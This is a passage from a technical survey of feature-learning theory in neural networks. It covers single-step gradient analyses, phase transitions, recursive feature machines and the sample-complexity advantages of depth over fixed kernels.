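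With a small step, each neuron moves by order $1/\sqrt n$, but the movements are aligned enough that the resulting rank-one change is comparable in size to the largest singular value of the initial weight matrix. If the activation and the target both have a linear part, regression on the updated features always does better than regression on the initial ones. It still cannot beat the best linear predictor, because the updated features still behave like a linear map of the input plus noise. The improvement fades as the width grows relative to $d$.

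A step $\sqrt n$ times larger moves each neuron by order one and can overcome this limit. For example, suppose the activation and $h$ are both the error function, erf, a smooth S-shaped curve. Its nonlinear part contributes 0.040 of its mean square of 0.465, so the error of fixed kernels levels off at 0.040. After one large step, the error is of order $d/N$, which tends to zero as the number of examples per coordinate increases.

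This happens because a neuron whose weights have shifted by $\sqrt3\,\beta$ computes $\mathrm{erf}(w \cdot x + \sqrt3\, \beta \cdot x)$, and averaging this over the random part $w \cdot x$ gives exactly $\mathrm{erf}(\beta \cdot x)$. The size of the shift varies with $c_j$, so a wide network contains some neurons with nearly the right shift, and the readout can use those neurons.

Few pairs of activation and target give a guarantee this strong. When both are tanh, the theorem guarantees an error below the fixed kernels' limit, but not one that tends to zero. For many other pairs it guarantees no advantage over fixed kernels, and simulations suggest that one step is not enough to gain one. If $\mathbb{E}[h'(Z)] = 0$, as for $h(z) = z^2$, the vector $g$ is pure noise, so the first step learns nothing about $\beta$.

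### Phase transitions in multi-index models

Gradient descent can still find such a direction, but only later in training and only with enough data. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study targets that depend on a few projections of normally distributed inputs. They call a direction hard if knowing the label and the projections onto the other relevant directions does not change the expected value of the projection onto it. In $y = (\beta \cdot x)^2$, the direction $\beta$ is hard because $x$ and $-x$ have the same label. If a generic target treats the projections onto two directions symmetrically, the sum of those directions is easy and their difference is hard.

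Earlier work had shown that a few steps of gradient descent learn the easy directions. Montanari and Wang let $N$ and $d$ grow in a fixed ratio, keep the number of neurons fixed and train only the hidden weights. They prove that after any fixed number of steps, the weights remain almost orthogonal to the hard directions.

What happens next depends on the curvature of the loss. For a single neuron $\sigma(\theta \cdot x)$, the matrix of second derivatives has the form

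$$\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N q_i\, x_i x_i^\top,$$

where the number $q_i$ depends on the label $y_i$ and on $\theta \cdot x_i$. The label carries no information about the sign of $\beta \cdot x_i$, but it does carry information about its square, so this weighted average is different along $\beta$. With enough examples per coordinate, the difference shows up as a separate negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector leans towards $\beta$. The loss curves downwards in that direction, and gradient descent can follow it. With fewer examples, sampling noise hides the eigenvalue. The change happens abruptly at a critical ratio $N/d$.

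For $y = (\beta \cdot x)^2$ without noise and one neuron with the GELU activation, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the predicted threshold is about 6.0 examples per coordinate. Simulations with up to 4,000 coordinates agree well with this prediction. The best known efficient algorithm needs only 0.5 examples per coordinate. Both methods use a weighted average of the matrices $x_i x_i^\top$, but the algorithm's weights are designed to make $\beta$ stand out, whereas the loss and the activation determine the weights in gradient descent. With 4,000 coordinates, the threshold is 2,000 examples for the best algorithm and 24,000 for gradient descent, while a fixed kernel needs about 16 million, ignoring constants, for a quadratic target.

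The same mechanism can explain grokking, in which a network first fits its training data and only much later starts to predict well on new data. In a run with 5,000 coordinates and 87,500 examples, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its initial value. Later the neuron turned towards $\beta$, and the gap between the two losses closed. The delay grows as the number of examples falls towards the threshold, because the negative eigenvalue is then harder to separate from the other eigenvalues.

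The proof covers the curvature after a fixed number of steps. Escaping along the new direction takes a number of steps that grows with $\log d$, and Montanari and Wang support this part with a heuristic argument and simulations.

### A kernel that acquires the target's period

In Chen's experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU neurons each learned $\sin 2x$ from 20 points between 0 and $2\pi$, under the mean-field scaling. During training, the sums entering the second hidden layer changed substantially, and that layer's kernel acquired the same periodicity as the target. The kernel then gave high similarity to points that were far apart on the line but at the same phase of the wave.

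Chen also measured how well each layer's kernel matches the labels, using a score that compares the centred kernel matrix with the matrix of products $y_i y_j$. Averaged over ten runs, the second layer's score rose during training and ended higher than the first layer's. The example is very small. Chen notes that this alignment still has no theoretical explanation.

Freezing the trained hidden layers and refitting the readout would again give kernel regression, except that the kernel would now depend on the training data. Models between fixed and fully trained networks help show how much of the benefit comes from that dependence.

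### Training a few neurons

He, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, leave most hidden neurons at their random weights and make a share $P$ of them trainable. For two-layer networks of width $n$, they bound the squared approximation error by a constant times

$$\left[\Big(P + \frac{1-P}{\kappa_0}\Big)\, \frac{n}{\log n}\right]^{-\alpha}.$$

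The number $\kappa_0$ measures how badly the random weights match the target's kernel space. It is the largest factor by which these weights undersample any region of weights required for that space. In effect, one trainable neuron is equivalent to $\kappa_0$ fixed ones.

In one of their cases, the input has five coordinates and the initialisation makes the biases ten times too large relative to the other weights, so $\kappa_0$ is about 68 and $\alpha$ is 1.75. Making 4.1% of the neurons trainable reduces the bound 90% as much as making all of them trainable. In a network of 1,000 neurons, these 41 count as much as about 2,800 fixed ones.

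The figure reflects the poor initialisation more than the effect of training. With correctly scaled biases, the same formula requires 38% of the neurons to be trainable. The proof also involves no training. It assumes that the target lies in a fixed kernel space, and it draws the trainable neurons from the distribution that best suits that whole space rather than the particular target. When He and colleagues trained networks of up to 15 layers, they mostly saw the same pattern of a rapid early gain followed by diminishing returns.

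In a constructed example from the same paper, a network with two hidden layers does adapt neurons to the target, $x_2^2 + \frac12 x_3^2$ minus its mean, on inputs from a cube. The random first-layer neurons respond to the irrelevant coordinate $x_1$ with a probability of 99.98%, so with no trainable neurons the bound on the squared error is $1/9$, the target's entire variance. Two trainable neurons can compute $\max(x_2, 0)$ and $\max(-x_2, 0)$, whose sum is $|x_2|$. A block of 20 random second-layer neurons then provides enough bends to approximate $x_2^2$. With two more trainable neurons for $x_3$, the bound falls to 0.00003, although the other 216 hidden neurons keep their random weights.

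### Random weights with learned covariances

In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) go further and keep every hidden weight random. Training determines only the distribution the weights are drawn from. In the simplest version of their rainbow networks, the weights in layer $l$ are normal with a covariance $C_l$ estimated from a trained network. If every $C_l$ is the identity matrix, the kernel is the conjugate kernel. Otherwise each layer first multiplies its input by $C_l^{1/2}$, stretching it as the single gradient step did along $v$, and then applies random features.

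Networks with several layers also require an alignment step. Two wide networks can have the same kernel while their hidden features differ by a rotation, because rotating all feature vectors together leaves their dot products unchanged. The weights drawn for the next layer must then be rotated in the same way to match the features. Guth and colleagues therefore align each newly sampled layer with the corresponding layer of the trained network before sampling the next. They prove that the kernel of the resulting network converges to a non-random limit as the widths grow.

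The test on CIFAR-10 used networks with seven hidden layers, whose spatial filters are fixed and whose learned weights only mix channels. The trained network had 92% accuracy. A network with hidden weights newly sampled from the same covariances reached 85%, and refitting its readout raised this to 89%. The trained network's individual weights can thus be replaced while keeping most of its accuracy, as long as their covariances stay the same.

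The untrained convolutional kernel of Shankar and colleagues reaches 90% with a different architecture, so these accuracies do not prove that the covariances have to be learned. The weights give more direct evidence that training builds a useful covariance. In a smaller network, projecting a layer's weights onto about 30 of 128 directions did not reduce accuracy. During training, the weights grew along the leading directions one after another, while the neurons' positions relative to each other hardly changed. Reversing the growth along these directions after training nearly recovered the random initial weights.

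The inputs alone determine part of this covariance. The leading principal components of a layer's input activations, which are computed without that layer's weights, cover much of the subspace that the weights occupy after training. This overlap is greater in the early layers, while the labels matter more in the later ones.

The normal distribution is a good model only for networks that are wide relative to the difficulty of the task. It fails on ImageNet at practical widths, where some neurons specialise in recognisable patterns that a covariance cannot describe.

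### Recursive feature machines

One can also learn the stretch without a neural network. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, start from an ordinary kernel and repeatedly reweight its inputs. Their recursive feature machine uses the kernel

$$K_M(x, y) = \exp\!\Big(-\gamma \sqrt{(x-y)^\top M\, (x-y)}\Big)$$

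and starts with $M$ equal to the identity. It fits a kernel regression $f$ to the data, replaces $M$ by the average gradient outer product

$$M = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^\top,$$

and repeats both steps. Directions in which the prediction changes quickly get more weight in the next round, and directions that do not affect it drop out.

If $f$ equals a single-index target $h(\beta \cdot x)$, every gradient is a multiple of $\beta$, and $M$ is a multiple of $\beta\beta^\top$. The kernel then compares inputs only by their projections onto $\beta$. This also works for even targets. For $(\beta \cdot x)^2$ and standard normal inputs, the gradients average to zero, but their outer products average to $4\beta\beta^\top$. The method can therefore find a direction that a neural network's first gradient step misses, if the first regression is accurate enough for its gradients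 to be informative.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues chose this matrix because they believe trained networks compute it. They hypothesize that for each layer's weight matrix $W$, the product $W^\top W$ is proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to the layer's input. In networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85.

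They prove the relation only in special cases. In the simplest, there is one training example $x$, and the first layer is trained from zero. Each gradient step adds a multiple of $x$ to every neuron's weights, and the gradient of the output also points along $x$, so both matrices are multiples of $xx^\top$. For deep ReLU networks, their theorem assumes that all later layers are random and independent of the first.

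An experiment with images of aeroplanes and trucks isolates the effect of the reweighting. Each image has a small star in one corner whose colour identifies the class. Of the 553 training images, only 53 show trucks. The first kernel regression fitted all the training images but had 55.8% accuracy on a balanced test set. After further rounds, $M$ concentrated on the star's pixels and test accuracy reached 100%. The accuracy of a neural network trained on similar images rose from about 80% to 99.4% in the same way. Both methods learned from the data to rely on the star, although this would be a fault in a real classifier.

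On the 121 tabular datasets, recursive feature machines had the highest average accuracy among 182 methods, including neural networks, random forests and the tangent kernel. They took 40 minutes in total, compared with 5 hours for the neural networks. The same kernel without reweighting generally had higher error on the larger datasets.

The recursive feature machine remains a kernel method throughout training, and its advantage comes from choosing the kernel after seeing the labels. The counting bounds for fixed features therefore do not apply to it. However, the matrix $M$ acts only on the raw inputs and corresponds to the first layer of a network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues leave open which tasks and architectures benefit from features learned in deeper layers.

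## What trained depth adds

One trained hidden layer can find the directions in which a target varies, but some targets vary in every direction. For example, $g(x^\top A x)$, where $A$ is a symmetric matrix and $g$ a function of one variable, can depend on every coordinate of $x$, though only through the quadratic feature $x^\top A x$. A network with two hidden layers can first learn this feature and then learn $g$, which is a one-dimensional problem once the feature is known. A fixed kernel has to learn the whole function at once because its features cannot adapt to $A$.

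### Learning a quadratic feature first

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, analyse this target for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Their network has three layers of weights:

$$f(x) = a \cdot \sigma\big(W h(x) + b\big), \qquad h(x) = \phi(Vx).$$

The first-layer weights $V$ stay random, and $W$ starts at zero. Training takes one gradient step on $W$, redraws the biases $b$, and then fits the readout $a$ on fresh examples.

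Before the step, the network's output is zero, so the gradient for each second-layer neuron is proportional to the average of $y\,h(x)$ over the examples. After the step, the sum that the neuron receives on a new input $x'$ is therefore proportional to

$$\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N y_i\, \frac{h(x_i)\cdot h(x')}{n} \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[y(x)\,\kappa(x,x')\big],$$

where $n$ is the width of the first layer and $\kappa$ its conjugate kernel. In other words, the learned feature is the target averaged against the conjugate kernel. This averaging multiplies the degree-$k$ part of the target by the eigenvalue $\mu_k$, which is at most of order $d^{-k}$, so the part of lowest degree dominates. Here that is the quadratic part, since the target is even and has mean zero.

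If $A$ acts on many directions about equally, then in high dimension $x^\top A x$ is nearly normally distributed, and $g(x^\top A x)$ is almost uncorrelated with any quadratic form orthogonal to $x^\top A x$. The quadratic part of $g(x^\top A x)$ is therefore close to a multiple of $x^\top A x$. As long as $g$ has a linear part, all the second-layer neurons receive the right feature, and the readout only has to fit $g$.

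The highest-degree parts of the target determine how many examples kernel regression needs, because the kernel norm divides by the kernel's eigenvalues. The gradient step instead multiplies by these eigenvalues, and the network recovers the high-degree parts from the quadratic part by learning $g$.

If $g$ is a polynomial of degree $p$, a kernel needs on the order of $d^{2p}$ examples. The three-layer network needs $d^4$ for any $p$, or $d^2$ if the activation $\phi$ has no constant or linear part, because those parts add sampling noise unrelated to the quadratic feature. For input dimension $d = 100$ and a cubic $g$, these counts are $10^{12}$, $10^8$ and $10^4$, ignoring constants. The ReLU has a constant and a linear part, so only the $d^4$ bound applies to it, and for quadratic $g$ this bound is no better than the kernel's. For general $g$, the error bound also contains a term of order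 $d^{-1/6}$ that more examples do not reduce. Ignoring constants, this term is below 0.1 only when $d$ exceeds a million.

Earlier guarantees for two-layer networks on these targets require a power of $d$ that grows with $p$. For one choice of $A$ and $g = \max(t, 0)$, Nichani and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every two-layer network, however it is trained. This target compares the squared lengths of two halves of $x$'s coordinates. To match the three-layer network's guaranteed error, a two-layer network needs either its width or its weights to grow faster than any polynomial in $d$. With a stable step size, gradient descent on a network of polynomial width cannot reach such large weights in polynomial time.

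The same approach works for higher-degree features. In *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023) prove that about $d^k$ examples are enough for a large class of degree-$k$ features, whereas kernels need about $d^{kq}$ if the outer function has degree $q$.

### Training the first layer as well

Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, train all three layers. Their basic target is

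$$f^*(x) = g\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt r} \sum_{i=1}^{r} a_i\, P(w_i \cdot x)\Big), \qquad r = d^{\varepsilon},\quad 0 < \varepsilon < 1,$$

where the $w_i$ are orthogonal directions, $P$ is a polynomial of degree $k$ and the inputs are normally distributed. The first layer needs about $d^{1+\varepsilon}$ examples to find the directions, one for each of their coordinates. The second layer then has to learn a degree-$k$ polynomial in only $d^\varepsilon$ variables, which takes about $d^{k\varepsilon}$ examples. Its output is the argument of $g$, and fitting $g$ takes few further examples.

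In the paper's main example, $g$ is tanh, $r = \sqrt d$, and $P$ is the sum of the second and third Hermite polynomials. The table shows the predicted number of examples for each part of the target.

| Method | Quadratic part | Cubic part | Whole target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | $d^2$ | $d^3$ | no fixed power of $d$ |
| Two-layer network | $d^{1.5}$ | $d^{1.5}$ | no fixed power of $d$ |
| Three-layer network | $d^{1.5}$ | $d^{1.5}$ | $d^{1.5}$ |

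With $d = 10{,}000$ inputs, $d^{1.5}$ is a million and $d^3$ is a trillion. The two-layer network does better than the kernel because its first layer finds the relevant directions. Its readout then works like a random-feature model with 100 inputs. But the network still has to fit the tanh of a polynomial directly, and the next terms have degree six in those 100 variables, so fitting them again takes $d^3$ examples.

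The two-layer rates come from a heuristic argument. The theorem covers three-layer networks trained one layer at a time, with each first-layer neuron's weights held at unit length. The second layer takes a single gradient step, rescaled by the inverse covariance of its input features. Without this rescaling, the step would need $d^{2k\varepsilon}$ examples, or $d^3$ here. The theorem also requires equal $a_i$ and a $g$ with no Hermite components of degree 2 to $k$. The tanh has a degree-3 component, so the theorem does not cover the main example, though Dandi and colleagues consider the condition technical.

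In simulations closer to ordinary practice, Dandi and colleagues trained all three layers of a network together on a version of the tanh target, using standard mini-batch gradient descent. The network began to learn at around $d^{1.5}$ examples and performed about as well as one trained layer by layer, which beat the two-layer network. Both hidden layers aligned with the target's features at around the same number of examples. For targets with more levels, they prove only that a layer can learn the final feature if the layers below have already recovered theirs exactly.

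### Composed polynomials without gradient descent

In *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026) consider how much data a hierarchy requires separately from how gradient descent behaves. Their target combines $d^\varepsilon$ random polynomial features of degree $k$ in a quadratic form and applies a function $g$ to the result. If $k = 2$ and $g$ is the identity, the target is a polynomial of degree four, and a kernel needs about $d^4$ examples to learn it.

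The method lists all Hermite products of degree $k$ in a vector $\varphi(x)$ and computes the average of $y\,(\varphi(x)\varphi(x)^\top - I)$ over the examples. If the label carries information about the square of some combination of these products, that combination should appear as an eigenvector with an unusually large positive or negative eigenvalue. The leading eigenvectors estimate the first-level features, much as the curvature of the loss reveals hard directions in multi-index models. Repeating the computation on these estimates gives the quadratic form, and a one-dimensional regression then fits $g$.

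The first stage has to estimate about $d^k$ coefficients for each of $d^\varepsilon$ features, which suggests that it needs $d^{k+\varepsilon}$ examples in total. The second stage needs only $d^{2\varepsilon}$ examples. For $k = 2$, $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and 100 inputs, the predicted total is 100,000 examples, compared with 100 million for the kernel. In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the error changed near the predicted number of examples.

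The proof covers only part of the procedure. For $\varepsilon < 1/3$, Tabanelli and colleagues show that the matrix has the right values along the true features, and that the second stage works if it receives those features exactly. It remains a conjecture that the leading eigenvectors recover the features. The method also starts from an explicit list of polynomials, so its rate does not automatically carry over to a neural network.

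### Deep hierarchies of labels

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, January 2026) proves a theorem that covers hierarchies of any depth but requires labels for the intermediate features. Each input has many yes-or-no labels, coded as $\pm1$. A first-level label is the sign of a polynomial of degree at most $K$ in the input, and a label at any higher level is the sign of such a polynomial in the labels below it. The polynomials have bounded coefficients, and their values stay a minimum distance from zero. In an image, the levels might run from the colour of a pixel through curved lines to leaves.

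Parities show what the extra labels provide. There are 186 billion parities of eight bits out of 100, so by the counting argument a fixed feature set needs about 93 billion features to capture half of a typical parity. Suppose that every example also comes with the parities of four pairs of the relevant bits, and of the two groups of four that these pairs form. Each label is then a product of two simpler parities, and the hierarchy has three levels with $K = 2$. Regression with the conjugate kernel cannot use the extra labels because it learns each output separately.

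The network consists of residual blocks:

$$z \;\mapsto\; z + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 z + b).$$

The weights $W_1$ and $b$ stay random. Training adjusts only $W_2$, one block at a time, starting from zero. Untrained blocks pass their input on unchanged, and a fixed orthogonal matrix turns the result into predictions. Each block is therefore a random-feature model whose inputs are the predictions learned so far. Training it means fitting a linear readout, which is a convex problem.

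Daniely proves that random features of this kind can approximate any polynomial of bounded degree and moderate coefficients. The first block therefore predicts all first-level labels correctly. The second level is harder because these predictions have the right sign but are far from $\pm1$, for example 0.1. A polynomial that computes the next label from exact signs may fail on them. Further blocks solve this by approximating $1.5t - 0.5t^3$, which moves every prediction towards the nearer of $-1$ and $1$. Applying this function seven times raises 0.1 to 0.97. Once the predictions are close enough to $\pm1$, the next block can learn the second level, and the process repeats.

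In Daniely's 2017 guarantee, the whole network stays close to a single random-feature model on the raw input, and the main examples are constant-degree polynomials. The new theorem applies the same kind of approximation repeatedly, each time to a representation that training has changed. The degree can grow by a factor of $K$ at each level, so ten levels with $K = 2$ can reach degree 1,024. Any polynomial-size circuit appears as a label in some learnable hierarchy. According to Daniely, earlier results covered only targets that logarithmic-depth circuits can compute. The new theorem makes no assumption about the input distribution.

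For constant $K$, the required network size and number of examples are polynomial but enormous. For example, a problem might have up to 100 input variables and 100 labels in ten levels, where each label is the product of two simpler ones. To predict all the labels correctly on 90% of inputs, the bounds require about 120,000 blocks and, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, about $10^{40}$ examples. Daniely expects that much better bounds are possible.

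The assumption about labels is the furthest from practice, because every training example must come with all its labels, while real examples usually come with one. No one has yet proved that gradient training of a network succeeds with one label per example. The proof also relies on training block by block, on having as many hidden coordinates as labels, and on an unusual loss that becomes infinite when a prediction has the wrong sign or exceeds 1 in absolute value.

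Daniely argues that human teachers provide suitable labels because the labels reveal parts of the computation in the teachers' brains. In a simplified model, the teacher is a layered circuit, and each extra label is a majority vote over a few randomly chosen gates in one layer. Enough of these labels almost certainly form a learnable hierarchy. If each layer has 100 gates, each vote uses three gates, and all $2^{100}$ inputs are possible, the theorem requires more than 60,000 labels per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors.

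### When higher layers correct lower ones

Training one layer at a time works in these proofs because something separates the lower-level feature from the rest of the target. In Daniely's model the extra labels do this, and for the quadratic feature it is the near-normal distribution of $x^\top A x$. Otherwise, a lower layer trained alone can learn the wrong feature. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, give the example

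$$x_1^4 + 2x_2^4 + 0.1\,\big(x_1^4 + 2x_2^4 + x_3^2\big)^2 .$$

Ideally, a lower layer learns $x_1^4 + 2x_2^4$ and a higher layer uses it to compute the squared term. But a lower layer trained alone fits the entire target as closely as a degree-four polynomial can. The result might be $(x_1^2 + \sqrt{0.1}\,x_3^2)^2 + 2x_2^4$, which wrongly mixes $x_3$ into the feature. If the layer is then frozen, every later layer inherits this error. If both layers train together, the higher one gradually learns to fit the squared term, so including $x_3$ in the lower one no longer improves the fit. Allen-Zhu and Li call this improvement of lower layers backward feature correction.

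In networks with quadratic activations and skip connections, training a higher level together with the lower ones provably improves the lower levels' features. The proof covers targets built in levels, where each level contributes less than the one below. If successive levels have weights 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the squared error in the first level's features is of order 0.01 while only that level trains, and it falls to order 0.0001 once the second level has trained as well.

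With $L$ levels, the target has degree $2^L$. A kernel needs $d^{\Omega(2^L)}$ examples or an equally long computation, while the network needs only polynomially many examples and polynomial time. The theorem lets $L$ grow with $d$, but more slowly than $\log\log d$, which is below 3 even when $d$ is a million. Allen-Zhu and Li do not prove that layer-by-layer training fails on these targets, but they know of no other simple algorithm that succeeds. Their algorithm adds layers in stages and keeps training the earlier ones. It also uses special penalties and a matrix decomposition when it adds a layer.

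They tested the effect on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a 34-layer residual network. They first trained only the lowest 9, 13 or 21 layers, then froze some or all of these layers and trained the rest of the network. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for single networks.

| Second stage of training | 9 layers first | 13 layers first | 21 layers first |
|---|---|---|---|
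| Freeze all of them | 69.8 | 72.1 | 76.1 |
| Let the top 4 of them change | 76.2 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
| Let the top 8 of them change | 79.9 | 78.3 | 77.6 |
| Train all layers | 79.3 | 79.4 | 79.1 |

Freezing the 9 layers that were trained first lowered performance by almost ten points, even though they needed only a small correction. After the first stage, a typical neuron's weights had a correlation of 0.965 with its weights after full training but only 0.051 with its random initial weights, so these networks were far from the lazy regime.

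The experiment shows that lower layers benefit from training together with higher ones, but it does not isolate the mechanism in the polynomial example. Layers trained to feed a classifier directly may also discard information that later layers could have used. Freezing them would then reduce accuracy even if they had not learned any higher-level signal.

### Ordinary training and real data

None of these theorems covers standard SGD on all layers from the start, and most of them require a known distribution of inputs.

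| Result | Training | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | second layer, then readout; first layer random | evenly spread over a sphere |
| Wang and colleagues | layer by layer | normal |
| Dandi and colleagues | layer by layer | normal |
| Tabanelli and colleagues | eigenvectors instead of gradient descent | normal |
| Daniely | block by block, with all labels | any |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | layers added in stages, earlier ones keep training | normal and some mixtures |

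The evidence for ordinary joint training is experimental. Simulations by Dandi and colleagues support the predicted rate, but for a target they built to have a hierarchy. The CIFAR-100 experiment uses real images, whose true hierarchy, if any, is unknown.

Some measurements fit the assumption that higher levels contribute less. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a network with two hidden layers classifies more than 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while increasing the depth from seven to eight adds less than one percentage point. They also cite earlier experiments in which networks failed to learn hierarchical targets whose higher levels contributed too much, even though a network of the same kind had generated the labels. A hierarchy in the data may therefore not be enough for a network to learn it.

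Diminishing returns from depth are only weak evidence that a target is hierarchical, since a target without a hierarchy could also produce them. Fixed convolutional kernels also classify about 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so classifying most of these images does not require learned intermediate features. A direct test would need to identify intermediate features in real data and check that each is a simple function of those below it. Daniely lists such a test as future work, and Nichani and colleagues leave open what their learned feature would correspond to on CIFAR-10.
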